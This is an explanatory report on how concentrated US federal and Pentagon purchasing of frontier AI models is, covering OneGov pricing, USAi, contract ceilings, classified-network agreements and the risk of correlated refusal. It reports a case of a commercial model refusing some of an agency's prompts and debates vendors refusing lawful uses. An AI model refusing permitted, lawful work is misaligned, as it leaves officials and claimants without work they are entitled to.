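# How Concentrated Is Government Buying of Frontier AI Models, and What Would It Mean if a Model Refused?

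## What does a government buy when it buys a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at the time. Officials use them to summarize documents, draft letters, repair old software and analyze intelligence. Only a handful of companies develop them, and governments mostly buy from OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and, through its office software, Microsoft.

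A government usually buys a frontier model as a service, in which a company supplies AI outputs for as long as the agency keeps paying. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, examined 13 federal AI purchases and found that most of the contracts behind them were for services. Several companies may stand between the official using the model and the vendor, the company that develops it. This supply chain determines whether many government functions depend on one company's model, and how many of them would stop if the model stopped helping.

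### One request and the layers beneath it

A hypothetical benefits officer has a disability claim with 140 pages of medical records and letters. The officer opens the claim in the agency's software, presses a button marked "summarize", and half a minute later reads a one-page summary.

The button belongs to the top layer, which is either office software or a larger system assembled by an integrator. An integrator is a contractor, such as the data company Palantir, that builds a vendor's model into a government system. The software sends the text of the claim onward with a standing instruction about what a summary must contain. The officer may not know which model receives them. In June 2026 Microsoft still listed Anthropic's models as unavailable in its government clouds for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word and Excel. From August, according to *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft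 365 Copilot Government Community Cloud* (2026), premium license holders in one of those clouds could choose Claude as well as OpenAI's models at no extra cost, if an administrator at their agency had turned the option on. That setting determines whether the agency has one model vendor or two within the same product.

The next part of the purchase is the cloud host, which runs the model on its own computers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells models from Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI through a service named Bedrock, inside a cloud region reserved for sensitive government work. A cloud service needs authorization under FedRAMP, a federal security program, before agencies can rely on it, and a tool that an agency builds on an authorized host inherits much of that approval. AWS advertises that customers can move between models by changing one address in their code, but this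 leaves out the work of checking the quality of the new model's summaries.

The bottom layer of the purchase is the model, which for the officer's purposes is a very large fixed file of numbers that turns one text into another. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down once it is on Pentagon systems. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use. Anthropic's ordinary commercial version has live safeguards that can step in during a conversation, so two agencies that both use Claude may have bought rather different things.

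The choice of model also affects which facts reach the officer. Tech Policy Press' *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* compared how ChatGPT, Claude and Grok analyzed the same government rule on AI exports using the same checklist. ChatGPT and Claude picked out the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance duties and audit mechanisms, while Grok treated it primarily as an export-control document. A test on one rule is weak evidence, but a disability claim leaves at least as much room for models to differ in what they emphasize.

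The officer's request doesn't pass through the contract vehicle, but everything described above depends on it. A contract vehicle is a pre-negotiated agreement that agencies can order from without running their own competition. It sets the terms, and payment goes through it. The best known in the United States is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of approved sellers and set prices run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. It covers everything from office furniture to medical equipment. The Pentagon can also sign "other transaction" agreements, which are mostly outside the ordinary procurement rules and suit prototypes. Often a reseller takes the order, so the name on an invoice may be neither the vendor's nor the host's.

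The agency comes last, deciding who may use the tool and answering to the claimant for the result. An agency sometimes gets a model without deciding to buy one. GAO found that GSA itself had acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the seller had included a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not requested.

The number of suppliers depends on which layer is counted. Suppose the officer's agency runs Copilot for letters, a Palantir system for fraud cases and a home-made tool on Bedrock for old code. It has three suppliers and three contracts, but all three tools could be running on Claude. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, fear this overlap and describe Claude as a common layer beneath Palantir, Copilot and Bedrock. Their evidence shows that the overlap is possible more than that it is typical. They were writing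 in early July, before the government version of Copilot offered Claude, and Bedrock carries several other developers' models. An agency could just as easily use OpenAI's model for letters, Claude for code and Grok for contracts, all through Bedrock. It would then have three model vendors and one host. If one model declined a task, only one office would be affected, while a failure at AWS would affect all of them.

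### Permission, ceilings, money and use

Public claims about who supplies the government usually rest on one of four quantities, and they can point in opposite directions.

Permission to buy is the easiest part to see. In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Multiple Award Schedule, which spared agencies months of negotiating their own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). By late November 2026 GSA's *Buy SI*, its shopping page for AI, listed offers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity (which sells an AI search tool) and xAI. A listing doesn't oblige agencies to order anything. GSA's newer agreement with OpenAI has no minimum order or spending commitment, and neither does the one with Anthropic.

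A contract ceiling is the most that a government may spend under an agreement, though headlines tend to treat it as a sale. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reports that the Pentagon had legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, or about 1% of the ceiling. (The CDAO is the Pentagon's digital and AI office.) More money could follow, and Breaking Defense took the one-year schedule as a sign that it would follow faster than on most large Pentagon technology contracts.

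Spending is a poor measure of how much an agency uses each model because prices differ so much. Under the offers on GSA's page, a whole federal agency can have Gemini for $0.47 until February 2027, while Claude and ChatGPT are billed by the token, the small chunk of text by which vendors meter use. If 10,000 people at an agency used Gemini every day and 50 programmers ran up a $100,000 bill on Claude, almost all of the agency's recorded AI spending would go to Anthropic, even though far more of its staff used Gemini. Where a model arrives inside other software, as with the maintenance chatbot, the accounts may show no AI spending at all.

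Of the four, daily use is the one that bears on refusal, and it is the hardest to find out. Most published numbers measure only something close to it. A GSA official said in May 2026 that more than 120 orders had made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people across government, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over 1 million users, including those in state and local governments. Even if all of them were federal employees, they would be roughly three in ten of the people with access. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports about 500 government organizations as customers and an eightfold rise since February in weekly users of its government product. Without a starting number, nobody can turn that rise into a share.

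Habit keeps agencies from using the full range of models that catalogs permit them to use. In a webinar that FedScoop covered, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said of AI tools that "most people just stay with whatever it is" because switching is such a pain.

Contract ceilings can make government buying look much less concentrated than it is in use. The usual index of concentration is the sum of the vendors' squared shares, which runs from near 0, with many small vendors, to 1, with a single one. Under the Pentagon's four equal ceilings, each vendor has a quarter, so the index is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, the lowest value possible with four vendors. If one of the four handled 85% of the daily work and the others 5% each (the numbers are invented), the index for the same contracts, measured by use, would be 0.85² + 3 × 0.05², or 0.73.

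Even an index of use doesn't show whether an office has a fallback, meaning a second model that is already approved and tested and can take over a function. An office that sends all its work to one vendor but keeps a fallback ready is in a better position than one that splits its work between two vendors and has tested neither on the other's tasks.

### Monoculture and correlated refusal

A single-vendor monoculture is a set of government functions that all depend on one vendor's models. Computer scientists borrowed the word from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of similar plants. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized the idea in 2021. In their model, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes it, decision-makers who adopt the same scoring rule can each choose sensibly and still leave society worse off, because their mistakes become correlated.

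Two agencies that use the same model will not necessarily meet the same refusals. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani 2022) tested whether decision-makers who share components end up failing the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably had that effect, but sharing an underlying model gave mixed results that depended heavily on how each user had adapted it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's general commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic already had a version built for national security users at the time. The company then worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

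Models from separate vendors may still share flaws. *AI in Government*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that one flaw could appear in several leading models at once because they have similar designs, overlapping training data and converging tuning methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the correlation between models' errors and examines a shared developer, a shared base design and model size as possible reasons for the similarity.

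Most of this research concerns errors. A refusal is a model declining a task because of its training, a filter around it or its vendor's rules. Unlike an error, a refusal is usually obvious to the officer. Correlated refusal means refusals that affect many government functions at the same time because of a shared cause. Monoculture makes it more likely but not certain.

A model can stop helping in four ways:

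1. Training: the vendor has trained the model to decline certain tasks.
2. Filters: separate software around the model detects a request or an answer and blocks it.
3. Usage policy: the vendor's contractual rules forbid a use, even one the model would carry out.
4. Withdrawal: the vendor ends the service, or the government orders its own agencies to stop using it.

The benefits officer might see these as a polite apology on the screen, an error message, an email from the agency's lawyers, or a missing button. Withdrawal leaves the claim unsummarized too, though it is not strictly a refusal by the model, and it has happened on a large scale. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company declined to drop two limits in its Pentagon usage policy, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In the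 continuing litigation, a district court ruled for Anthropic in August, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026).

People disagree about what to fear from that episode. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. People with different politics could have the same worry, because voters did not choose the vendor. If the law allows a use and elected officials want it, a company's private rules look like a poor reason to prevent it. The same concern applies to the benefits office, where a badly written rule about medical information could delay thousands of lawful claims.

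Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for firm limits to keep democratic governments from abusing AI, and holds that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people balk at unlawful ones. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a similar case for AI, arguing that human officers' duty to obey the law overrides their instructions and that AI systems designed to comply with the law would be harder to turn against democratic institutions. This supports refusing unlawful tasks, but it does not obviously support a vendor that refuses lawful ones, which is what the Pentagon objected to. Goodwin and Salem share the fear of abuse but find it troubling that a company's resolve, rather than law or oversight, stood in the way of it. They would rather strengthen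 the career civil service and have Congress write the limits.

Concentration makes a vendor's refusal matter more, both as a veto over the government and as a safeguard against harm. If a vendor handles a tenth of an agency's work and the agency has a tested fallback, the vendor's refusal has little effect either way, because the agency will hand the task to another model.

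## What did US civilian agencies get from the OneGov agreements?

An agency can give a refused task to another company's model only if it has a way to buy one. US civilian agencies often buy through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog in which each seller has its own long-term contract and price list. Sellers don't have to make the products they sell. Carahsoft, a reseller, holds one Schedule contract that covers the products of more than 300 other companies, according to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a decision on a competitor's complaint about the AI deals.

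GSA announced the listing of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on August 5, 2025, but the listing changed less than the announcement implied. Claude had joined Carahsoft's price list in July, and ChatGPT had been on it since June 2024, according to a companion decision by GAO. The more important change was in pricing, which came over the following weeks through a program named OneGov.

GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to buy common technology for the whole government as one customer. Agencies used to negotiate separately for the same software and often paid different prices. Under OneGov, GSA negotiates for all of them with the company that makes the product. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, defended the idea in FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* by asking whether anyone would prefer 50 agencies negotiating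 for similar services. GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) counted 19 agreements in the first nine months, most of them for ordinary software. An agency that wants a OneGov price must still place its own order, get quotes and document its choice under the usual rules, according to GSA's *OneGov IT* web portal.

### The dollar deals

On August 6, 2025, GSA announced that any participating federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, for $1. OpenAI added 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. On August 12, Anthropic offered up to a year of Claude, also for $1, and included Congress and the courts. Google's offer, announced on August 21, was a year of Gemini for $0.47, as Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reported. In late September, xAI undercut all three by offering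 Grok at $0.42 for 18 months, according to PYMNTS's *xAI Offers Federal Agencies Grok AI Models and Support for 42 Cents*. By the end of the year, Perplexity had joined at $0.25 per agency, and Microsoft had made Copilot free for the first year as part of a larger package of discounts on its office and cloud software.

Anthropic's OneGov deal offered Claude to each eligible participating agency for $1. GSA's original announcement advertised "Access for $1 Per Agency", and the buyers' sheet in Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative* likewise gives a price per organization. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, and Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, instead described the price as $1 per user, which would mean a bill of $60,000 for an agency with 60,000 employees. The per-user figure probably comes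 from the OneGov portal, where GSA listed Claude at $1 per user in August 2026. In May the portal had also listed ChatGPT at $1 per user, but GSA had corrected that entry by August.

According to Carahsoft's sheet, the $1 offer also covered only Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's two smaller model lines, and left out Opus, its most capable line at the time. GSA had promised access to Anthropic's frontier models, and its announcement did not mention this limit. An agency that evaluated Claude during the trial was therefore testing a weaker model than the one it might later buy.

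Most of the first offers were extended past their deadlines, usually with little notice. Carahsoft's sheet first listed August 10, 2026, as the end date for the Claude offer. Later versions changed it to September 30, and GSA's website then changed it to October 31. Google extended Gemini's price to November 15, a Sunday. GSA's website did not show the next deadline, February 28, 2027, until the following Tuesday, as FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reported. For those two days, agency officials could not tell from the website whether the tool was about to become much more expensive.

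### USAi, the shared platform

USAi, which GSA launched on August 14, 2025, gives agencies several vendors' models in one place. It has a chatbot for staff and an API for building models into agency software. It also has a console where managers can decide who uses which model, compare models on standard tests, write new tests and track how many tokens each model consumes. FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI among the suppliers of USAi's models, and reports that more than 20 agencies had USAi by December 2025.

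USAi may have been the most useful offering for an agency worried about refusals. The benefits office could run 200 old disability claims through three vendors' models and count how often each one declined or left out a diagnosis. It would then have a tested second choice, which a catalog listing alone cannot provide. According to FedTech, the platform adds no restrictions beyond those built into the models, so the office would see each vendor's refusals largely unchanged.

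Agencies that reach every vendor through USAi can all lose access to a vendor at once if GSA removes it from the platform, as GSA did with Claude after the President's order in February 2026.

USAi was free at first. In April 2026 GSA said that it would start charging agencies, according to Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). By September the USAi website listed a platform fee plus the cost of usage, and GSA did not answer FedScoop's request for specifics, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. This gives agencies an odd incentive not to compare models, since Gemini alone costs 47 cents and comparing it with its rivals on USAi costs an amount that GSA has not published.

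### From flat fees to meters

On September 10, 2026, GSA announced a second agreement with OpenAI, which replaced the flat $1 fee with payment by use. For 27 months from October 1, agencies pay half of OpenAI's normal price per token and nothing for access to the platform. OpenAI also waived a license fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, and opened the discount to state, local and tribal governments. Anthropic's second deal, on October 27, takes 40% off tokens for Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the API. Anthropic applied the discount immediately to direct purchases and promised to extend it to purchases through cloud providers in the following months.

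These were the offers on GSA's page as updated on November 25, 2026:

| Product | Price | Offer ends | Eligible governments | How to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAi | Platform fee plus usage costs | No date given | Federal | USAi website |
| Anthropic: Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal | Reseller |
| Google: Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal | Reseller |
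| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal | Reseller |
| Perplexity: Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal | GSA's online store |
| xAI: Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal | Reseller |

The page has four more rows, for customer-service tools, cloud services, large technology contracts and the OneGov portal, all without set prices. Copilot has no row of its own because Microsoft's discounts are on the portal.

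An agency that pays by use no longer risks paying for thousands of unused licenses, but it can't easily predict months ahead what it will owe. Wilkinson quotes the research firm Gartner's complaint that vendors explain poorly how they count and bill tokens. In the same article, Forrester analyst Tracy Woo warned that a few heavy users can run up much of the bill. Government budget officers have less room for unexpected costs than those in private companies. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed named pricing and overall cost among their difficulties in buying AI.

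Such a bill could grow quickly. Anthropic reports that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies has risen about twentyfold in a year. If one agency's use grew at that pace from a starting bill of $100,000 at list prices, it would owe $1.2 million after the 40% discount. An established customer paying by the token would probably see a slower rise, because the twentyfold figure includes agencies that were new to Claude and much of the growth came while Claude cost a dollar.

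GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports. This is sensible, but a hard limit can also cut off access to AI. If 30 offices share one token budget and it runs out in August, all 30 lose access to the model in the same week, even though the vendor hasn't refused anything.

### Does OneGov expand choice?

Laura Stanton, the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, presented the second OpenAI deal as part of an effort to "expand choice, increase competition, and deliver value for taxpayers". The prices in the table partly support her claim. An agency could take Gemini, Grok and Perplexity for a combined $1.14 and hold accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic that cost nothing until somebody uses them. Because there are no minimum orders, an agency can keep a standby vendor for almost nothing in license fees. It would still have to approve the second model's security, test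 it and train people to use it.

The page also lists more sellers than it used to, though the increase overstates how many are new. When GSA updated the page on February 27, 2026, the day of the order against Anthropic, it listed only Google and OpenAI. The November page lists five companies, but the xAI and Perplexity deals already existed in February, and Anthropic was returning to the catalog after being in it the previous summer.

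Only four of the five companies on the page develop their own frontier models, so an agency looking for a fallback should count Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The fifth, Perplexity, offers a product that runs on several leading models, according to the portal. An official who turns to it after ChatGPT declines a task may therefore get another OpenAI model.

The first round of deals was even more concentrated among resellers. The dollar offers for ChatGPT and Claude were both changes to the price list in Carahsoft's contract, and Carahsoft also handled Google's offer. A dispute over Carahsoft's contract could have interrupted all three. OpenAI's new agreement reduces this risk by letting agencies buy from the company directly, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces.

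Ask Sage, a small business in Virginia that sells generative AI tools to organizations, filed protests with GAO on August 15, 2025, against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals. It argued that a $1 unlimited license departed from normal commercial pricing, would lock agencies in and would hinder later competition. GAO dismissed both protests that December on procedural grounds, without deciding whether these claims were true. It found that GSA had changed the price list in an existing contract, which GAO does not review, and that Ask Sage lacked standing to object because it supplied its products through Carahsoft and was not itself a bidder.

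GSA says in the portal's list of common questions that OneGov does not create lock-in, because agencies choose which products they need and must still open their orders to competition. That is true under the rules, but competing is harder in practice when one bidder charges 47 cents for the whole agency. GSA also gives priority to larger companies, which makes it harder for newcomers. Its first tier consists of companies with more than $500 million in annual federal sales, and its lowest begins at $10 million. In December 2025, GSA had not yet set a date for dealing with companies below that.

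### Savings and dependence

GSA puts the savings from OneGov at about $1.68 billion, of which about $1.4 billion comes from AI agreements that widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is $400 per employee with access, whether or not they used the tools. A discount saves money only if the buyer would otherwise have paid the higher price, and many agencies would surely have bought fewer licenses, or none, at the normal price. GSA's announcement does not show how it calculated the total. The $1.4 billion is best read as an estimate of the value of the vendors' discounts, and federal spending probably fell by much less.

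Anthropic expects the discounts in its new deal to save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from a 40% reduction, the company is in effect forecasting that the government will use $2.5 billion of Claude at list prices and pay $1.5 billion for it by January 2029, far more than it paid under the earlier price of $1 per agency. Nobody has committed to spend that much, and the estimate may include state and local customers.

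Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argued in a March 2026 paper that the promotional price hides later costs. According to FedScoop's summary, staff build routines and projects around a tool over months, and an agency that switches must unwind them as well as pay for another license. She pointed out that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, warns against entry prices below cost, and she predicted that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal". She also thinks the lock-in is more behavioral than technical. An office held to Claude only by habit can move to Gemini within days if a refusal forces it to, although its staff will grumble and work more slowly for a while. If the vendors' free trials have instead made the office dependent on having some AI tool, a second vendor would meet the need.

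There are good arguments for the trials. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, search engines that Google overtook, and a one-year deal for a dollar commits them to very little. Geoffrey Sage of NASA's procurement office said the deals had helped the agency prove the tools' value, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Some agencies used the deals as a starting point for negotiating their own contracts. Public servants also can't easily judge AI tools without using them.

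The renewals in the autumn of 2026 were a first test of Tillipman's prediction, with mixed results. GSA obtained discounts of 40% and 50% with no minimum spending, which suggests it had some bargaining power. But OpenAI and Anthropic were competing with each other and with Google's price of 47 cents, and that competition may explain the terms better than GSA's negotiating skill does. Agencies also went from a trivial fixed price to an open-ended one, as Tillipman had expected. A harder test will come when Google's offer ends in February 2027 and those of xAI and Perplexity end in March. According to Carahsoft's page for the Gemini offer, agencies will have to renew at a price per user. Until Google's offer ends, an agency trying to save money has reason to move routine work to Gemini, and it could be most dependent on Gemini just as the low price ends.

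The totals that GSA and the vendors publish don't show whether agencies stayed with their first vendor because it was the best or because leaving was a nuisance. The Center for Procurement Advocacy, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, has asked the administration for a public inventory of OneGov software deals showing when each expires, how far its price will rise and which agencies take part, according to Washington Technology's *Industry offers government a playbook for handling OneGov expirations* (2026). The group's members sell to the government and want renewals to go smoothly. The inventory would also show how many agencies had signed up with more than one AI vendor.

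## Why did the Pentagon sign four developers and still depend on one?

By mid-July 2025, the Pentagon had agreements with four AI vendors. When it fell out with Anthropic early in 2026, Claude was still the only one of their models in use on its classified networks. The agreements paid for prototypes. To get a model onto a classified network, a vendor also needed a security clearance, an approved place to run the model and a way to integrate it with software that analysts already used. Anthropic was the first of the four to get its model onto those networks.

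### What the 2025 awards bought

The Pentagon's digital and AI office gave awards of up to $200 million each to OpenAI on June 16, 2025, and to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. For these awards, the office wanted "agentic" tools, meaning AI that carries out a task as well as advising on it. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of an agent that books the hotels for a holiday, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only suggest an itinerary.

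All four awards were "other transaction" agreements, which require the company to build and demonstrate a prototype for a fixed amount. The Pentagon must pay that amount, but it doesn't have to spend the rest of the ceiling or put the prototype into service. Breaking Defense pointed out that the four awards would total $800 million only if the Pentagon took up every option. The Pentagon's notices for Anthropic and Google each committed $1,999,998 at signing, the same as for OpenAI.

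Nine months later the sum had hardly changed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a contract database's entry for the OpenAI award, shows that by March 31, 2026, the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. The entry doesn't cover any other agreements through which the Pentagon may have been paying OpenAI.

These awards did not give soldiers or analysts access to a model. Staff could get access in other ways that summer, according to GovCon Wire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities*. Military headquarters could use an Army workspace that ran on software from Ask Sage, the small company that protested the OneGov deals a month later. The Pentagon also offered models inside its own data platforms. One of these, the Maven Smart System, had far more influence than the prototype awards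 on which vendor the Pentagon relied on for classified work.

### How Claude came to be alone

The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. A model approved only for Level 5 cannot be used on secret files.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Claude was therefore already in national security work when Anthropic received its $200 million award in July 2025. The company had gone through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, which allowed it to support classified projects. In June 2025 GSA and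 the Pentagon approved Claude for Levels 4 and 5, the highest security levels for unclassified work.

Anthropic reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms, so it did not have to persuade each command to install a new program. The most important platform was Palantir's Maven, which combines sensor data and intelligence reports on one screen, where officers can identify targets, compare ways of striking them and follow the results. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the Maven contract to more than $1 billion. About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026. By September, after the war with Iran had begun, more than 100,000 did, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Once Claude was part of Palantir's toolkit, its use could grow along with Maven's.

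Google might have become the developer the Pentagon depended on. It was the Pentagon's main industry partner when Project Maven began in 2017, but it withdrew a year later after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes this as part of a long shift in which the military gave up ownership of its own technology. Palantir owns the Maven platform, which public money helped to develop, and licenses it to the military.

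OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company did not seek a contract for classified work earlier because it did not think its safeguards were ready. xAI reached its agreement for classified use only in February 2026. Claude became the Pentagon's only model for classified work, seemingly without anyone deciding that it should, because Anthropic went through the vetting early, an integrator adopted Claude, and the other developers were late or unwilling.

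The Pentagon's own procedures made it hard to add a second model quickly. Cameron Stanley, who runs its AI office, has said that approval to operate a system can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. At that pace, a fallback requested in July 2025 might have arrived in January 2027. Computing power is scarce too. The military can't train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data center, and its secure computers are expensive, so running several large models side by side is costly. But the delay was partly due to priorities. After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon had ChatGPT and Grok working in Maven by September 2026, a little over six months after it signed classified agreements with their developers.

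Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that one of the Pentagon's mistakes was being "solely reliant on one model", as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said this was a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. He worried that the sole model might have been Gemini, or another that had fallen behind its rivals, and that troops would have been stuck with it. The same reasoning applies to refusals, since an office with no fallback is also stuck if its model refuses a task.

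Michael's account is hard to reconcile with what Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on February 24, 2026. According to the company's undisputed description of the meeting, he said the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". That was true of its contracts and unclassified systems, but the other vendors still had to be brought onto the classified networks, where the argument over Claude mattered most.

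### GenAI.mil, where Gemini was alone

The Pentagon built a second dependence on one vendor while it still had the first. On December 9, 2025, it opened GenAI.mil, a portal with Level 5 approval that gives commercial AI tools to its roughly 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on it, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. Claude was never added, although it already had Level 5 approval, because the Pentagon would accept it only if Anthropic agreed to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic kept its two limits.

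ChatGPT and Grok became available on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Gemini had been the only frontier model there for nearly nine months, during which the portal became the standard AI tool of all the armed services.

James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, mostly through what he called "homebrew" models from military laboratories. GenAI.mil had more than 1.3 million users by May 1, 2026, and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On September 22, Mazol said that it had 1.7 million users and that about half a million of them used AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about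 half a million ‘power users’*).

Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, quoted a top Pentagon official who gave a weekly user count larger than Mazol's total since the portal's launch. Both figures can't be right for the same date. Mazol's matches the one from early July, so he was probably repeating an old count. Either way, more than half of the people with access had tried the portal, which is a better measure of use than most civilian agencies can offer.

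These counts cover the whole portal, so they don't show how many people have moved to ChatGPT or Grok. At least 1.6 million users must have started on Gemini, because the portal offered nothing else until August 31. If Jessica Tillipman is right that most people stay with the AI tool they already have, Gemini will keep a large lead there for some time.

Staff had also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the portal by May, according to the Pentagon. It's hard to know what that number means. A senior official had put it at 100,000 only a week earlier, and one user told Vincent in September that it was impossible to build agents on GenAI.mil or to connect other software to it, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. The Pentagon may count any saved set of instructions as an agent. Those that staff made before August 31 depend on Gemini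 until somebody rebuilds them for another model.

ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the portal, is for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and lets people store files and make custom chatbots. Grok for Government has faster and slower modes and reusable "playbooks" for jobs such as market research and supply-chain management, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. (The Pentagon gets Grok under the name Starshield AI. Grok's developer, xAI, is now part of SpaceX.) The two overlap with each other and with Gemini in most office work, so they can serve as fallbacks. An officer whose request Gemini declines can paste it into ChatGPT without leaving the portal.

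### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use Grok on classified systems. OpenAI followed on February 27, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. Google came next, in late April, by amending its existing contract to extend Gemini to classified networks. On May 1 the Pentagon, which also calls itself the Department of War, announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight would supply Level 6 and Level 7 systems "for lawful operational use", in the words of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*.

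OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are the vendors on the list most likely to replace Claude on difficult work. Microsoft and AWS provide cloud services and infrastructure, according to Digital Today, and Oracle is also mainly a database and cloud company. NVIDIA supplies its Nemotron models, and Reflection is to supply others. Both companies' models are open, so the Pentagon can hold a copy and run it without the developer. This would protect the Pentagon if a vendor withdrew, provided the models were good enough for the work. But Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, pointed out in July that Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had yet to release any model publicly.

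Not all eight companies were ready to start. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already on contract while others were still settling details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not announce when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the companies were already authorized to run on the classified networks (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

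OpenAI published part of its contract, so its terms are the easiest to check. The Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes", subject to several conditions:

- The models run only in the cloud, which rules out installing them on drones or other equipment in the field.
- OpenAI runs its own safety filters and can update them, and its cleared engineers and researchers work alongside the government.
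- The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control.
- The Pentagon may not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans, under wording that the parties added on March 2.
- The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), need a separate agreement.

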